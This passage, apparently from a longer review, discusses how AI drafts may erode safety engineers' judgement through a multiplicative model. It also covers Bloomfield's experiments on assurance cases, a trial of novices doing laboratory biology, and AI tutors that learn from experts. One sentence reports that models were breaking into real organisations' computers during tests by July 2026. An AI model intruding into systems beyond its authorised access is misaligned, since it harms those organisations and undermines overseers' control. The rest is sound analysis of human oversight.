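4. Contextual understanding is recognising that the same failure can be minor in one place and deadly in another. An unexpected movement of a robot's arm matters little in a supervised factory cell, but a great deal in the home of someone with dementia.
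5. Judgement is a sense of how likely and how severe a harm is, which engineers develop by comparing their predictions with what happened.

Siddique thinks AI is most useful for work that depends on standards. The last three dimensions develop through long experience of consequences, and it is an open question whether an AI system can acquire anything like them.

An AI draft can weaken the reviewer's reasoning in four ways. Siddique gives each a value for the share of her ability that remains:

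| Mechanism | What happens | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The engineer looks for the kinds of hazard that the draft contains | 0.8 |
| Attention allocation | She spends about 70% of her effort checking the draft and 30% looking for what it missed | 0.3 |
| Confidence asymmetry | She doubts hazards that she found and the AI did not, and drops some of them | 0.7 |
| Time compression | Managers see how quickly the draft appeared and cut the time for analysis, for example from 40 hours to 24 | 0.6 |

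The effects multiply, so she keeps 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 10%, of her ability to find hazards that the draft missed. If the AI finds a share *a* of all hazards, the engineer would find a share *h* on her own, and *s* is the 10% that remains, then together they find

a + (1 − a) × s × h.

Suppose a system has 100 hazards. The engineer would find 85 of them alone, and the AI finds 65. Of the 35 that the AI missed, she now finds about 0.10 × 0.85 × 35, or three. The finished analysis contains 68 hazards, 17 fewer than if she had never seen the draft. For this way of working to match the engineer alone, the AI would have to find about 84 hazards by itself. (Siddique gives the threshold as 74%, but the paper's own formula gives 84%.)

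The five dimensions, the four mechanisms and the formula are theoretical, and Siddique says that nobody has measured the four values in safety work. The paper cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. This is good evidence that AI assistance can do harm, but it doesn't show that the four effects multiply or how large they are. The value for attention also looks too pessimistic. An engineer who searches for 30% of the usual time will probably find more than 30% of the hazards she would have found, because she finds the obvious ones first.

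Siddique's remedy is for the engineer to complete her own analysis before asking the AI what she missed, which has an expected result of 90%. If people and the AI work separately and then combine their lists, the expected result is 88%. But the 88% figure is calculated for three engineers, and the formula gives almost the same result without the AI.

The formula also has a consequence for training that Siddique does not discuss. Suppose a novice working alone would find only 40 of the 100 hazards. If she reviews the AI's draft instead, the finished analysis contains about 66, almost as many as the 68 in the experienced engineer's analysis. Managers who see only the finished documents would have little reason to pay for experience, or to give the novice the slower, unaided practice that might help her gain it.

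### Preferring the worse report

Robin Bloomfield raised a related problem in a March 2025 talk, *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (Bloomfield, 2025). He distinguished two kinds of struggle. One makes an assurance case good because the effort makes people understand the system. The other is only the labour of managing long documents, and a case is good despite it. AI can safely remove the second kind, but removing the first could leave a company with a good document and nobody who understands the system.

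Bloomfield twice asked his audience, "Why did I prefer the 'worse' safety report?" His slides do not state an answer, but his argument suggests one. British nuclear regulators treat a safety case partly as a way for a company to show that it understands its plant. A clumsy report may show that its writers worked through a difficulty and know where their evidence is weak. A polished report could come from people who could not answer a regulator's follow-up questions, and AI makes such reports easy to produce. Clumsy reports can also come from people who understand nothing, so a regulator still has to question the writers.

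He also reported some small experiments. In one, Google's Gemini Pro translated 285 claims from real assurance cases into a simple logical form. It altered or lost the meaning of about 13% of them. For example, it reduced "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" to "complexities". Translating the claims back into English exposed many of the errors, but could hide a mistake that the model had made consistently. Bloomfield suggested that a claim that is hard to translate may be unclear, so reviewers could use the failures to find unclear claims.

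In another experiment, he asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for defeaters, meaning reasons why an assurance argument might fail. He found the exchange useful for building understanding, and the two models' lists differed enough to serve as a second opinion. Neither model found the defeater he judged most important, although both found the general class it belonged to. He noticed the omission because he already had his own view, which a novice might not have. He also warned that the search was "somewhat addictive" and could displace real thinking.

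Bloomfield estimated how many defeaters remained using a method that biologists use to count fish, though he did not consider his figures meaningful. If two lists contain n₁ and n₂ items and share m of them, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. Lists of 30 and 20 items with 12 in common would give an estimate of 50. The method assumes that the lists are independent, but two models with similar training data will tend to find and miss the same items, which makes m too large and the estimate too low.

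### Novices in a laboratory

Siddique calls for controlled studies of safety engineers using AI. For now, a biology trial provides indirect evidence on whether AI help can replace hands-on skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience who spent up to 39 four-hour sessions attempting a series of tasks, including growing human cells and producing a virus. They had no teacher or written procedures. A randomly chosen half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet.

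Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells, 69% against 55%, though this difference could also be chance. The AI group also generally got further, with a higher share reaching each of 21 steps out of the 22 that Hong and colleagues tracked. When all the tasks were pooled, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

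The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. People with AI ordered materials sooner, but because of these errors they were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which fits Collins's idea that some knowledge has to be shown. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

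Mid-2025 models therefore did not replace hands-on skill, although they may have made it somewhat easier to acquire. AI has advanced enormously since then, and by July 2026 models were breaking into real organisations' computers during tests. Current models would probably make far fewer mistakes about DNA, but it is less clear whether they are better at teaching someone to handle cells without contaminating them.

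The trial has limited relevance to AI assessors. Assessors work mostly on a screen, where an AI tutor can examine the same records they do, so it might help them more than it helped people doing lab work. But assessors seldom get feedback as clear as lab workers do when their cells die. The trial also compared AI with the internet, not with a human mentor, and did not test what people could do without the AI afterwards.

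### Tutors, records and systems that watch experts

AI might also make expert judgement easier to pass on. Ide acknowledges that it could help novices directly by giving them many examples and guidance on demand, but leaves this out of the model. Mentors in AI safety are scarce, and an AI tutor could take a trainee through hundreds of test records that no mentor would have time to discuss. To avoid the competence shadow, it could ask for her verdict before giving its own. It could also plant flaws in some of the records to provide the feedback that real assessments often lack. But she would only practise finding the kinds of flaws that somebody had already thought of.

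AI could also make written records easier to use. A tool that reads an engineer's design as she works could show her lessons she would not think to look for in a database like NASA's. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) proposes a similar framework for medical devices, in which a language model supports engineers with safety knowledge grounded in evidence.

Structured methods may help as well. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that such methods make it more practical for AI to help assess the risks of frontier models, because they divide the analysis into defined sub-tasks and document how each conclusion was reached. A trainee could follow that trail and question each step. However, a senior engineer would otherwise give such small, well-defined sub-tasks to a trainee.

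A more ambitious idea is to have AI learn from experts while they work. *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (Yuan, 2026) proposes systems that record, over long periods, the faint signs of trouble that experts notice before any formal measure changes. The experts would regularly confirm or correct the system's interpretations. Yuan does not want to fully automate their judgement, and expects organisations to need a new kind of specialist to run these systems. The paper does not test such a system.

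For AI assessors, such a system could log which test records a senior colleague reread, what she suspected and whether later tests confirmed it. This would preserve evidence of her judgement that is missing from ordinary records. After enough cases, the system might pick out odd endings like those of attempts 14 and 52, even if nobody could state a rule for recognising them.

It would also learn her mistakes, except where outcomes had corrected them. New staff might trust it too much, just as weapons designers feared their successors would put too much trust in simulation codes. If the system worked well enough that the company stopped training juniors, the company might have no experts left in twenty years to correct it.
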